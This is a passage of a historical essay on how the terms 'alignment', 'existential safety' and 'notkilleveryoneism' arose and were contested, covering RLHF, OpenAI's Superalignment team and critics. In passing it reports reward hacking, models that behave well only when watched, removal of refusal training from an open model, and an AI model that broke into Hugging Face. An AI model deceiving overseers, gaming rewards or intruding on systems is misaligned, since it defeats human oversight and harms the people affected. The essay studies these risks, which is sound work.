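Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave what several readers considered the best argument for Christiano's definition. Researchers had usually divided the problem into defining the behaviour they wanted and then building a machine to produce it. A small mistake in the definition could be disastrous if the machine was powerful enough. With Christiano's definition, they could instead divide the problem into getting a machine to try to help and making it competent enough to succeed. A well-meaning but incompetent machine would make mistakes, though probably few that caused human extinction.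 Shah also noted that well-meaning people exist, but he could not imagine anyone writing down the best behaviour for a given goal. He conceded that the approach was informal and that hardly anyone had tried it.

### Who used the word first

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime contributor to Less Wrong, liked Shah's explanation but objected to the definition. He considered it urgent to help people understand their own values and to protect those values from manipulation by other AIs. Under Christiano's definition, both problems became matters of competence rather than alignment, so anyone who called alignment the most urgent problem would imply, perhaps unintentionally, that these two mattered less.

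He also worried about machines that met the definition. A sincerely helpful AI might give people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt. It might answer a request for moral advice with a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. In searching for ways to improve the world, it might find options that appealed to people only because of some weakness in their values, much as an image can be designed to fool an image classifier.

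Wei Dai argued that MIRI had used "alignment" broadly before Christiano narrowed it, and that the older meaning should have priority. He cited, among other sources, Christiano's own *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for research proposals that defined the subject as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". The table gives the main evidence in the dispute.

| Date | Text | What "alignment" or "aligned" referred to |
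|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | MIRI's research agenda | A machine that reliably pursues beneficial goals |
| 2016 | A talk by Yudkowsky | No definition, but he expected difficulty in pointing AIs "in an intuitively intended direction" |
| By January 2017 | Yudkowsky's Arbital page | All research on getting good real-world outcomes from advanced AI |
| 2017 | A post by Vladimir Slepnev | Giving machines humanity's goals, including research on related social and political issues |
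| Undated | Christiano's call for proposals | Building AI systems that robustly advance human interests |
| April 2018 | Christiano's definition | An AI that is trying to do what its operator wants |

Christiano at first thought the Arbital page was newer than his own use of the word, because the Internet Archive had not saved a copy until late 2017. Wei Dai had a screenshot of an edit from January 2017, and Christiano conceded the point. But he maintained that people had rarely used the word as broadly as Yudkowsky defined it. He argued that almost all the topics Arbital listed under alignment were also part of the narrower problem, and that MIRI's agenda and Yudkowsky's talk were both about a machine's goals. Wei Dai replied that the Arbital page explicitly included questions such as how quickly an AI might become more capable.

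Wei Dai was right about the dates, but they do not settle which meaning came first, since MIRI had used "alignment" in both senses from the start. Most topics in Christiano's call for proposals, such as how to train an AI to provide information that helps a person evaluate its actions, would fit his later definition. But he also invited work on how to define the right behaviour for an AI, and on what people would decide if they thought for much longer. That work, which descends from CEV, is hard to fit under a definition that concerns only whether the AI is trying to do what people want.

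Christiano accepted part of the criticism. He regretted having written that he preferred the narrow meaning because the broad one included many less urgent problems, since a definition should not decide which research matters most. He still wanted separate names for separate problems so that people could compare them. According to Wei Dai, Christiano switched to "intent alignment" after the discussion. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, Christiano began to explain "alignment" and then offered "intent alignment" as the more specific term. The compromise did not preserve the broad meaning of "alignment", and Wei Dai later remarked that he seemed to have lost the argument.

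### A forum and a newsletter

Two days after Christiano published his definition, Shah sent the first *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of new research, to himself and one test recipient. A year later it had 889 subscribers, he reported in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). He estimated that researchers in the field would account for only 100 to 200 of them, even if most had subscribed.

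Shah looked up 25 subscribers at random to find out who the others were. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find another five. The rest included students, people at AI start-ups and members of the existing community. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a newsletter with "alignment" in its title could reach researchers outside the founders' circle. Most of the jumps in its readership came from publicity. It gained 139 subscribers after the first announcement and 112 in the week when Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, recommended it on Twitter.

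The new name made more difference to the field's main forum. MIRI had named its Agent Foundations Forum after one kind of research. Arnold's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) gave this as a reason for replacing it, because agent foundations was only "one particular paradigm" and people working in different paradigms needed to talk to one another. Under the broader name, Christiano's essays on training AI systems could appear beside MIRI's essays on the theory of agents.

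According to the EA Forum, the trial version of the AI Alignment Forum dates from 10 July 2018. Many posts appeared at once because participants in a MIRI summer programme had spent the day writing them, so the first burst of activity under the new name came largely from people MIRI had already recruited. When the forum opened fully that October, Habryka (2018) said in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one of its main purposes was to help newcomers start technical research. Its organisers commissioned three series of introductory essays and copied every post to Less Wrong, where anyone could comment. Only approved members could post on the forum itself, and one Less Wrong reader complained that this arrangement advertised everyone else's lower status.

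### GPT-3 and human feedback

Until 2020, most readers of these sites were discussing machines that did not exist. That year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger (2026) recalls that it could do many of the things ChatGPT later did, but only for people who knew how to prompt it. For example, a user who wanted the French for "apple" could type a list of fruits with their French names, ending with "Apple" and an arrow, and GPT-3 would usually supply "Pomme". If the user asked it to translate the word, it might respond with another question, as if continuing a page of exercises.

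GPT-3 therefore had abilities that it did not reliably use when asked. Krueger thinks this persuaded many AI researchers that alignment was a real problem, separate from making a system more capable. They had thought it silly to talk about what an AI wanted.

The main remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had used an early version in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a formula for a good one. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and about 900 such choices were enough.

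For a language model, people first write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare the model's own answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model might learn to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly, a form of reward hacking.

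OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful, produced less toxic text, and performed only slightly worse on standard language tests, though it still made simple mistakes.

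This was an impressive result for intent alignment, because a model less than a hundredth of the size could hardly have won by knowing more. But the preference test measured how much people liked the answers to prompts OpenAI had selected. It could not distinguish a model that was trying to help from one that had learned what helpful answers look like, though the difference hardly mattered to a company selling access to the model.

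Some people disputed whether such work was alignment. One Less Wrong reader said that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions was a capability problem. Christiano partly agreed, replying that teaching a model to understand an instruction makes it more capable, but that training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. By this test, much of the work on InstructGPT counts as alignment, though one training run can improve both understanding and compliance.

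### Did OpenAI rename its product work?

At OpenAI, the people hired to study alignment brought their method into the product. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the default for paying customers, and said that this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product, after several years of such research. OpenAI's alignment team led the project, and Christiano, who had run the company's work on aligning language models, was a co-author. This order of events suggests that OpenAI was not merely renaming its product development "alignment", which would have been the kind of relabeling Drexler accused nanotechnologists of.

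OpenAI's name for the method was less important. Christiano was already working on the same problem when he still called it control, and a "control team" could have developed RLHF just as well. Customers would have wanted models that followed instructions even if nobody had heard of alignment, and OpenAI was not alone in wanting them. Google researchers had built FLAN, which learned to follow instructions from existing academic datasets, and called their method "instruction tuning". OpenAI acknowledged FLAN as related work.

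The word changed meaning as the product succeeded. After a technique called alignment made a language model much more pleasant to use, other companies adopted both the technique and the word. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it presented alignment as a way to close the gap between openly available models and the best commercial ones. The operator in Christiano's definition became a customer, whose wishes the model should follow within limits set by the company. A researcher could now work on alignment for years as an ordinary part of making a product.

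The name's effect on recruitment is harder to isolate. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists, ranked technical alignment research as the most valuable career path it knew of. But the page with this ranking had "AI safety" in its title and used the two terms interchangeably in its text. Readers may also have been persuaded by the page's argument about extinction or its description of some well-paid jobs.

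### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had been running its alignment research. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning machines much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In 2014 "alignment" alone had meant this kind of problem. OpenAI's decision to add a prefix suggests that the plain word had come to mean work on existing models.

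There were good reasons to treat the problem separately. RLHF relies on people to tell good answers from bad ones, and they may be unable to judge the work of a machine far more capable than they are. Krueger adds that a smarter machine might deceive its trainers by behaving well only while they are watching. And if companies let AI systems design their successors, those successors may work so differently that today's methods no longer apply. This worry resembles MIRI's old question of how a machine could trust a successor smarter than itself.

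That December the team published an experiment that imitated the first difficulty. A small model took the place of the human trainer and labeled examples, with many mistakes, for a much larger model to learn from. The larger model often outperformed the small one, though it did less well than it could have with correct labels. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers to work on similar questions. These problems were new for a company to fund, and they had been proposed by people hired to work on alignment.

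The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, to continue the same kind of research. A distinctive name and a public promise evidently did little to protect the team inside a company with a very successful product.

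Geoffrey Irving's career is a longer example of research that continued while team names changed. According to *An Alignment Journal*, an announcement of a planned academic journal, he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Only one of these names contains "alignment". Across these jobs he has been known for his work on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers so that a person can judge a question too hard to settle alone.

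### The word at an academic conference

By 2025 the subject had its own place at a major academic conference. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American association in the field, announced a special track on AI alignment for its 2026 meeting. Language Log's *Alignment* (2025), a post on a blog run by linguists, reproduces the call for papers. The organisers wanted to make sure that the goals and actions of increasingly capable systems were "aligned with human values", and listed eight topics:

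- value alignment and reward modelling
- scalable oversight and control
- robustness and security
- interpretability
- governance
- superintelligence
- evaluation
- participation, meaning how to involve the people whom AI affects in choosing its values

Under this heading, researchers who train reward models for chatbots could submit papers alongside people worried about superintelligence and those who study public participation, a subject close to AI ethics. The organisers had returned to a definition nearly as broad as Yudkowsky's, and the narrow commercial meaning had not displaced the broad one among academics. The track gave researchers in these areas a common place to publish, though several of its topics were much older. Scalable oversight and robustness had been among the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and FLI had invited work on security and control in 2015.

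Some of the linguists' readers disliked the word "alignment". One objected that the people who deploy AI systems need aligning, not the systems. Another, who worked in technology, had once been told "I am totally aligned with you" by a manager after raising a concern.

### Products and extinction

In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023), the computer scientist Jessica Dai argued that the financial interests of OpenAI and Anthropic often turned alignment work into "product development in disguise". Both companies trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest. She thought these were reasonable aims for a chatbot but doubted they would protect against catastrophe. A company that wants to please most customers can average their opinions, and has little reason to deal properly with deep disagreements about values or with customers who have bad intentions. She compared RLHF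 to the focus groups that companies have long used to test products.

She also doubted that the training changed much beyond the models' surface behavior. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they produced a "Mei Ling" and a "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and struggling against demanding parents. Both models avoided slurs but repeated the stereotype. Some of the principles used to train Claude called for choosing the answer that implied the AI had good intentions, which a model could satisfy by sounding good.

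Jessica Dai did not want the companies to stop this research, but she found it too much of a coincidence that the leading approaches to preventing extinction were also so good for sales. The history of RLHF explains much of the coincidence. Christiano and his colleagues developed the method years before anyone could sell a chatbot trained with it, and companies then funded the part of alignment research that improved their products. So alignment was not product work from the beginning, but the history supports her concern about where the money went afterwards. Her example of the two students is also difficult to rebut, because human approval of a model's answers is weak evidence about what else the model has learned.

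### Alignment as an accelerant

Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, argued in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that alignment research, by making AI more useful, makes it easier to sell and so brings dangerous abilities closer. Before RLHF, chatbots were often offensive. The method made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, governments and the press to accept, and its success helped start an expensive race to build superintelligent machines.

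Nielsen's argument applies even if machines stay under human control. Understanding nature well enough to cure diseases also means understanding how to cause them. A superintelligent machine that obeys its user could help a member of a doomsday cult design a virus. Its makers can train it to refuse, but others can remove that training or build a machine without it. Nielsen cited an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent a few hundred dollars modifying an open model to give far more help with making pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks that if enough people have access to such power, it matters little whether the machines do what they are told.

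Many readers thought he meant that nobody should align superintelligent machines. He replied in a postscript that they had confused alignment with making such machines safe for humanity. He compared alignment to arm strength in swimming, which a swimmer with weak arms may need to improve to reach the Olympics, though one who thinks about nothing else will eventually become a worse swimmer. He wanted more people to work on governance and on defences outside the AI companies. He objected partly to the name, because people who call the whole task "solving alignment" can easily overlook the parts that aren't alignment.

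Christiano had considered the charge against RLHF in a 2023 essay. He thought the method had sped up AI only modestly, and that holding it back would have left people underestimating what models could do until a more sudden jump later. FLAN partly supports his view, because it shows that companies had other ways to make models follow instructions. But it also weakens any claim that making models obedient required alignment researchers. Nielsen's broader point holds either way, because under Christiano's definition even perfect intent alignment does nothing to stop a malicious user.

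### What an "aligned" model may still lack

Krueger instead complains that the many meanings of "alignment" nearly always make the situation sound better than it is. A company may call a model aligned when it has behaved well in tests. But developers do not write a model's goals into it, and they have no reliable way to read them afterwards. Krueger uses "the assurance problem" for the task of establishing whether a model is trustworthy, and suspects it is much harder than training the model to behave. When a researcher says alignment is going well, listeners cannot tell whether that includes the assurance problem.

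He also thinks it is misleading to talk about "solving" alignment, because existing methods never work perfectly and nobody knows how well they need to work. The standard depends on the task. A translation program only has to translate what someone gives it, but an agent that predicts what its owner will want next and does it without being asked needs a much better model of the owner's values, and its mistakes may be hard to undo. A machine can also be aligned with a company that cares only about profit, or with people planning a coup.

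Christiano had already answered part of this in an earlier discussion. He denied that "alignment" had ever had one clear meaning that outsiders then corrupted, and blamed the community for defining its terms badly. The evidence from 2014 to 2018 mostly supports him. He had also said from the beginning that an aligned AI could make serious mistakes, so people who treat intent alignment as a guarantee of safety are ignoring his definition. But Krueger's warning does not depend on the word ever having had one clear meaning, because a customer who reads that a model is "aligned" is unlikely to look up which definition the company used.

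Others have tried to fix the terminology. In a discussion under *Don't call it AI alignment*, Bensinger wanted to keep "AI alignment" for the technical side of getting good outcomes, though he admitted that it could be confused with both "value alignment" and "intent alignment". A Less Wrong contributor polled Twitter users on whether alignment meant making AI good or making it do what its makers intend, and found them about evenly divided. He proposed "goalcraft" for choosing an AI's goals and "aimability" for getting it to pursue them. He thought the lack of a name for goalcraft had pushed researchers toward aimability, where they could measure progress and publish papers. That is plausible, but easily measured progress would attract researchers to aimability whatever it was called.

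### Back to what the machine is trying to do

Alignment teams in late 2026 still train models to follow instructions, but much of their work concerns agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They test whether these agents misbehave, look for ways to monitor them, and try to infer a model's goals from its internal activity and written reasoning. In August 2026 a Less Wrong post proposed evaluations to investigate an OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is one of the recent posts that link to Christiano's definition. A model capable of such a break-in can easily understand instructions, so investigators have to ask what it was trying to do.

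## "AI existential safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

By 2020, "AI safety" covered work on self-driving cars as well as work on human extinction. Two newer names could have distinguished the work on extinction from the rest. Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued for "existential safety" in a long report that year, and two or three years later Yudkowsky began calling his subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". Some researchers and funders adopted "existential safety", while "AI notkilleveryoneism" was used mainly by people who already feared extinction.

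### Survival as the test

Critch had worked in the older field. He had been a research fellow at MIRI and had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, according to the Future of Life Institute's interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. By 2020 he was working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

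In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) complained that no technical research agenda they knew of discussed extinction from AI explicitly and at length. MIRI's agendas, which they knew, mostly took the danger for granted and went on to the mathematics. They gave several reasons for the omission. One was that most research that might prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, so people who want to be concrete write about those. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with its cleaning robot, as an example. Another was that science fiction had made the idea of extinction by AI famous before many people studied it seriously, which put some academics off.

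They thought ordinary safety was still relevant. No AI system in use in 2020 could threaten humanity's existence, in their view, but a method that stops a car from hitting people might also work on far more powerful machines. If the method stopped working as machines improved, it could do harm by making people overconfident. They took a similar view of fairness and accountability, which might become matters of survival once AI systems had enough influence over the world.

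Critch and Krueger focused on extinction rather than global catastrophe in general because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, while people can argue endlessly about what would count as a catastrophe or what would benefit humanity. This let them set aside the question behind CEV, of what humanity would want if it knew more. They left open whether humanity would be extinct if only digital copies of human minds survived, because they doubted that the answer would affect current research.

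They also avoided the word "superintelligence" and wrote instead about "prepotent" AI. An AI is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. A machine could be prepotent without being cleverer than people in general. A virus can kill a much larger organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and a machine that copied itself and consumed resources quickly enough might destroy a civilisation in a similar way.

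People need particular temperatures, air pressures, oxygen levels and foods, whereas machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Critch and Krueger inferred that most of the changes an unstoppable machine might make to the Earth would kill everyone, unless its makers took great care to prevent it. The argument treats the machine's effects almost as a random draw from all possible futures, which is doubtful for something people build for their own purposes. Critch and Krueger replied in part that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, and they declined to estimate them. CHAI (2020) went further when it announced the report, calling the threat from such a machine "arguably inevitable".

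### Why alignment might not be enough

Critch and Krueger defined alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well by the values of someone else, such as a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. They thought most technical research on catastrophic risk had concentrated on one person giving tasks to one system, a situation they did not expect to last. Once someone could safely hand important work to a powerful machine, they expected others to demand a share in controlling it, its makers to want to sell copies, and rival laboratories to imitate it.

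There will then be many machines with many owners, and the machines may together produce a result that no owner wanted. Critch and Krueger's historical example was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. They also imagined a company whose AI system lacks one crucial ability. The system finds an algorithm that another group has published and acquires the ability, and then nobody can stop it. Neither group had tried to align the dangerous system, because neither had built it alone.

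The report sorts its 29 research directions by the number of people and AI systems involved. A united institution counts as one person.

| People and AI systems | Research directions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one system | 12 | Learning what a person prefers |
| One person, several systems | 8 | Hierarchical learning with people in the loop |
| Several people, one system | 5 | Sharing control over whether a system runs |
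| Several people, several systems | 4 | Stable outcomes among many systems that people can live with |

The 17 directions that involve more than one person or more than one system are the report's main addition to alignment research. The other 12 include making systems transparent and finding reliable ways to shut them down, which alignment researchers were already studying. Critch and Krueger left out many social problems and smaller accidents, but said they were not judging how important those were.

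But the boundary they drew is quite loose. They expected people to pursue many of the 29 directions for reasons unrelated to extinction. Someone who studies how a committee can share control of a computer system may be working on existential safety or on ordinary computer security, depending on their purpose. In a later overview, Critch assessed established areas of AI research by how much contributing to them, or learning from them, might reduce existential risk. Whether someone works on "existential safety" therefore depends more on their aims than on their subject, which makes it hard to tell from a list of publications who is in the field.

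People might also manage many powerful machines without new technical research. Critch and Krueger pointed out that governments agreed to ban ozone-damaging chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They still thought it wise to prepare technical solutions in advance, since the world might become too unstable to develop them later.

The topics listed for Critch's interview include which alignment problems commercial incentives would solve and the danger that nobody would feel responsible for the rest (Future of Life Institute, 2020). That danger was a good reason to want a separate name. OpenAI soon had a strong incentive to make its language models follow customers' instructions, but a company earns little by studying how its machines might interact badly with a competitor's.

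### Who took up "existential safety"

*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), an essay by a blogger who had heard the interview, praised Critch for separating existential safety from safety and delegation from alignment. Bensinger later called "AGI existential safety" the most popular of the relatively unambiguous terms for making the arrival of very capable AI go well, and was content to use it until someone found a better one.

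FLI went further and put the term in the name of its Vitalik Buterin fellowships in AI existential safety, which support doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Applicants must explain how their proposed work relates to existential risk. This makes it harder to relabel existing work than it was in FLI's 2015 programme, but it is still possible because so many subjects might bear on extinction.

In one discussion of the term, a Less Wrong reader complained that people tend to shorten "AI existential safety" back to "AI safety". "Safety" was also confusing within the community, where "community safety" meant dealing with problems such as harassment. Another participant, who stressed that he worked on existential safety, wanted the phrase to describe a problem and the people concerned about it. He didn't think anyone could yet say which technical research belonged under it, and thought people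 should just say what kind of technical work they did.

An earlier term for the same subject, "AGI safety", had already become ambiguous. According to the philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), some researchers used it to signal a concern with future catastrophes, while the AI researcher Sam Bowman used it interchangeably with "AI safety". The paper also opposes a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. It defines AI safety as the prevention of harm from AI, so the field includes research on bias and surveillance as much as research on extinction. It also argues that people who study either kind of harm should have a voice in political debates about safety.

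Critch and Krueger could accept much of this, since they expected existential safety to overlap with both safety and ethics. Bristow and colleagues objected to using "safety" only for the risk of extinction, and the term "existential safety" addresses this one of their objections by leaving "safety" available for other uses. The remaining disagreement is about whether a separate label draws attention to a neglected problem or isolates the people who work on it.

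### The semantic treadmill

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, posted in October 2022, Soares (So8res, 2022) explained why he said he cared about alignment and not safety. He thought people who heard "safety" might settle for a harmless but useless machine, or conclude that nobody should ever take a risk. But he remarked that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need a new word. He apparently meant that a word loses its intended meaning as more people use it, so those who coined it have to keep finding replacements. In 1998, Peterson had predicted the same of "nanotechnology".

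Soares himself would call a machine safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, which is a very low standard. He compared this to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can probably improve without much difficulty. Anyone who could reduce the risk from a powerful and useful machine to 50% would probably understand it well enough to reduce the risk much further. The comparison is not very reassuring, because engineers can improve an unreliable circuit by running it many times and taking the most common answer, but nobody can do that with a machine that might kill everyone on the first run.

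He wanted AI to bring about an excellent long-term future, and regarded survival as only part of this. By that standard, "notkilleveryoneism" was a worse name than "safety", because it covered even less of what he hoped for. Its advantage was that other people would find it hard to use for anything else.

### From "alignment" to "notkilleveryoneism"

The date of Yudkowsky's first use is uncertain. legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, a dictionary entry based on Wiktionary, says he coined the word in 2023. If so, he did it very early in the year, because *AI #1*, the first issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, already had a section for bad "dontkilleveryoneism" opinions in February 2023. Christiano called "AI notkilleveryoneism" a "recent amusing proposal" in a discussion from about the same time. Yudkowsky may well have started using it in late 2022, not long after Soares wrote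 that he might need a new word.

Yudkowsky thought others had taken over the old names. One reader quoted him as saying that "AI safety" now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". Another replied, fairly, that people usually call those topics AI ethics. But "AI safety" had broadened, and companies were using "alignment" for training chatbots. "Notkilleveryoneism" is harder to take over in this way, because a company can plausibly call a more polite chatbot "better aligned" but can't plausibly say that politeness helps prevent human extinction.

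Christiano liked the word "notkilleveryoneism" but had little sympathy for the complaint behind it, because he did not believe "alignment" had ever meant only that AI doesn't kill everyone. He suggested using each name for a different thing. "AI safety" could mean reducing any harm from AI, and "AI existential safety" could mean reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. "Notkilleveryoneism" would then be the part of existential safety concerned with preventing an AI from deliberately killing everyone. Much of what Critch and Krueger worried about would fall outside this last category, because many machines with many owners could destroy humanity without any of them intending to.

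### A word for insiders

On 21 March 2023, MIRI published a post about a neglected class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", evidently including "alignment" in case some readers needed the old name as well. Mowshowitz kept his section of bad opinions for at least two more issues, by which time he was spelling the word "NotKillEveryoneism". A popular Twitter account adopted the name AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, although its handle is AISafetyMemes.

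The wider press kept to the older terms. A TIME profile (2023) described Yudkowsky, who coined "notkilleveryoneism", as one of the founders of "the field of AI alignment". It explained alignment as making sure that AI systems do what their creators want, which is roughly the sense he was trying to get away from. Academic organisers also kept the familiar language, as AAAI did when it announced its track on AI alignment for 2026. A name that sounds like a joke is a handicap on a grant application or a business card, which may be why fellowships used "existential safety" while "notkilleveryoneism" became the name of a meme collection.

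People who shared Yudkowsky's fears also disliked the word. The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)*, a list of posts about vocabulary, includes one from around spring 2023 titled "'notkilleveryoneism' sounds dumb". In a similar dispute about "foom", slang for an AI's very rapid self-improvement, one reader pointed out that "woke" also sounds a bit silly but has still been a powerful political label. But "woke" is one short syllable, and people can use it without first learning how to pronounce it.

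### Would everyone die?

A more serious objection concerns the word "everyone". A commenter on Less Wrong thought there was a substantial chance that AI would kill at least a billion people. But he considered it less than 50% likely that AI systems would kill literally everybody if they seized power, because they might share some values with people, and keeping humans alive would take few of their resources. He found it misleading for people to name their work after an outcome they don't mainly expect. By the same logic, he said, someone trying to stop Vladimir Putin from gaining power could claim to be working on preventing him from killing everyone in the United States.

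He added that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes admitted exceptions themselves. Yudkowsky had mentioned that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Soares was somewhat persuaded that leaving out such possibilities could mislead people. The commenter suspected that people had settled on "kill literally everyone" because it was easy to say and made a better story.

He was replying to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had defended the "notkilleveryoneism" pitch in *Response to nostalgebraist*. Byrnes argued that people don't need a theory about the distant future to oppose their own murder. This is probably the best argument for the word, because it appeals to anyone who wants to stay alive. Byrnes conceded that he should carefully distinguish the risk of extinction from that of an AI takeover. He also said he didn't use the word "notkilleveryoneism" himself,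 and a quick search of his writing found only vague statements about extinction, for example that the risk was serious and worth reducing.

People infer from a name what its users mainly fear, as the commenter's example of Putin illustrates, even though naming something to prevent is not the same as predicting it. "Existential risk" avoids this problem because it also covers futures in which machines keep people alive but leave them in charge of nothing. Critch and Krueger gave up part of this advantage when they restricted their report to extinction.

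### "Doomers"

As Yudkowsky and his allies discarded names, other people struggled to find one for them. One critic complained on Less Wrong that the movement had once called itself the AI safety or AI alignment community, and that Yudkowsky had led a campaign against both names. He said the replacement was unsuitable and had not caught on. People told him that "AI safety" now belonged to a different group and that "doomers" was rude, but he chose "doomers" because he would rather be rude than inaccurate.

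He promised to switch if the movement agreed on a name of its own. He thought "AI pessimist" was tolerable, but predicted that if it became popular, outsiders would take it over as they had taken over "AI safety". Another reader saw no hope of agreement and thought somebody should just launch a catchy name and see if it spread, which Yudkowsky had more or less done already.

Some people accepted the insult. Byrnes sometimes calls himself a doomer. He admits that this is probably bad for clear thinking and public relations, and adds, "But also: it sounds cool." The label poorly describes people who campaign to prevent a disaster they think is avoidable. The critic was right that a group can't withdraw its name and expect its opponents to wait for a new one. But he was only explaining his own choice, and opponents might have said "doomers" even if a respectable name had been available.

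### The warning without the word

Eight days after MIRI's post about notkilleveryoneism, Yudkowsky wrote for a much larger audience in *Time*. He thought the six-month pause proposed in FLI's new letter was far too short. He went back to the word "safety", which he disliked, and wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, even if "safety" meant only "not killing literally everyone" (quoted in jacquesthibs, 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*). A reporter soon raised the subject at a White House press briefing.

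In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was much blunter than the 2015 letter, and it came from an organisation with "AI Safety" in its name.

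That month Scott Worley observed in *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, a short post on his personal blog, that it had suddenly become acceptable to talk about the danger. Although he used the new word as his title, he credited the change to FLI's letter and Yudkowsky's response. He still found it awkward to say that more was at stake than the death of all humans, which was close to Soares's objection to "safety".

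The spread of the warning in 2023 is good evidence that it did not depend on the label. It is weaker evidence about names in general, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just shown millions of people what AI could do, and hardly any of those people had heard the word "notkilleveryoneism", so it had little chance to attract them or put them off. One participant in the discussion about existential safety argued that a word that reliably refers to catastrophe can become mainstream only after the idea does, and that even then people will water it down for a while. This is a plausible explanation for why the label did not spread. "Notkilleveryoneism" may have kept its meaning largely because so few people used it.

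When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for the general public again in 2025, they stated their argument in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list on 5 October. The title is open to the same objection about "everyone" as "notkilleveryoneism", but readers new to the subject can understand it immediately. In November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, published a reply in which they called their opponents "the AI safety community" and the book's argument a case for "AI doom".

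## A comparison: governments replace "safety" with "security"

People who worked on the problem chose all the names described so far. But in 2025 two governments renamed their AI safety institutes, which test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the country's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, would become the AI Security Institute. On 3 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

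"AI security" has several meanings. In computing, security usually means protection against attackers, so the phrase can refer to stopping outsiders from stealing a model or slipping it malicious instructions. Kyle mostly meant protecting the public from criminals and hostile states that use AI. The phrase can also mean protection from a model that works against its own developers. The British institute studies all three, so its new name was less restrictive than it sounded.

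### What Britain said it was changing

Kyle made his announcement at the Munich Security Conference. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the name would reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but it would gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

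Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained more fully why the government had dropped the word "safety", in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the parliamentary committee on science. He wrote that other parts of his department were already dealing with bias and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He ended by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them, the same worry that had led the field's founders to take up the subject.

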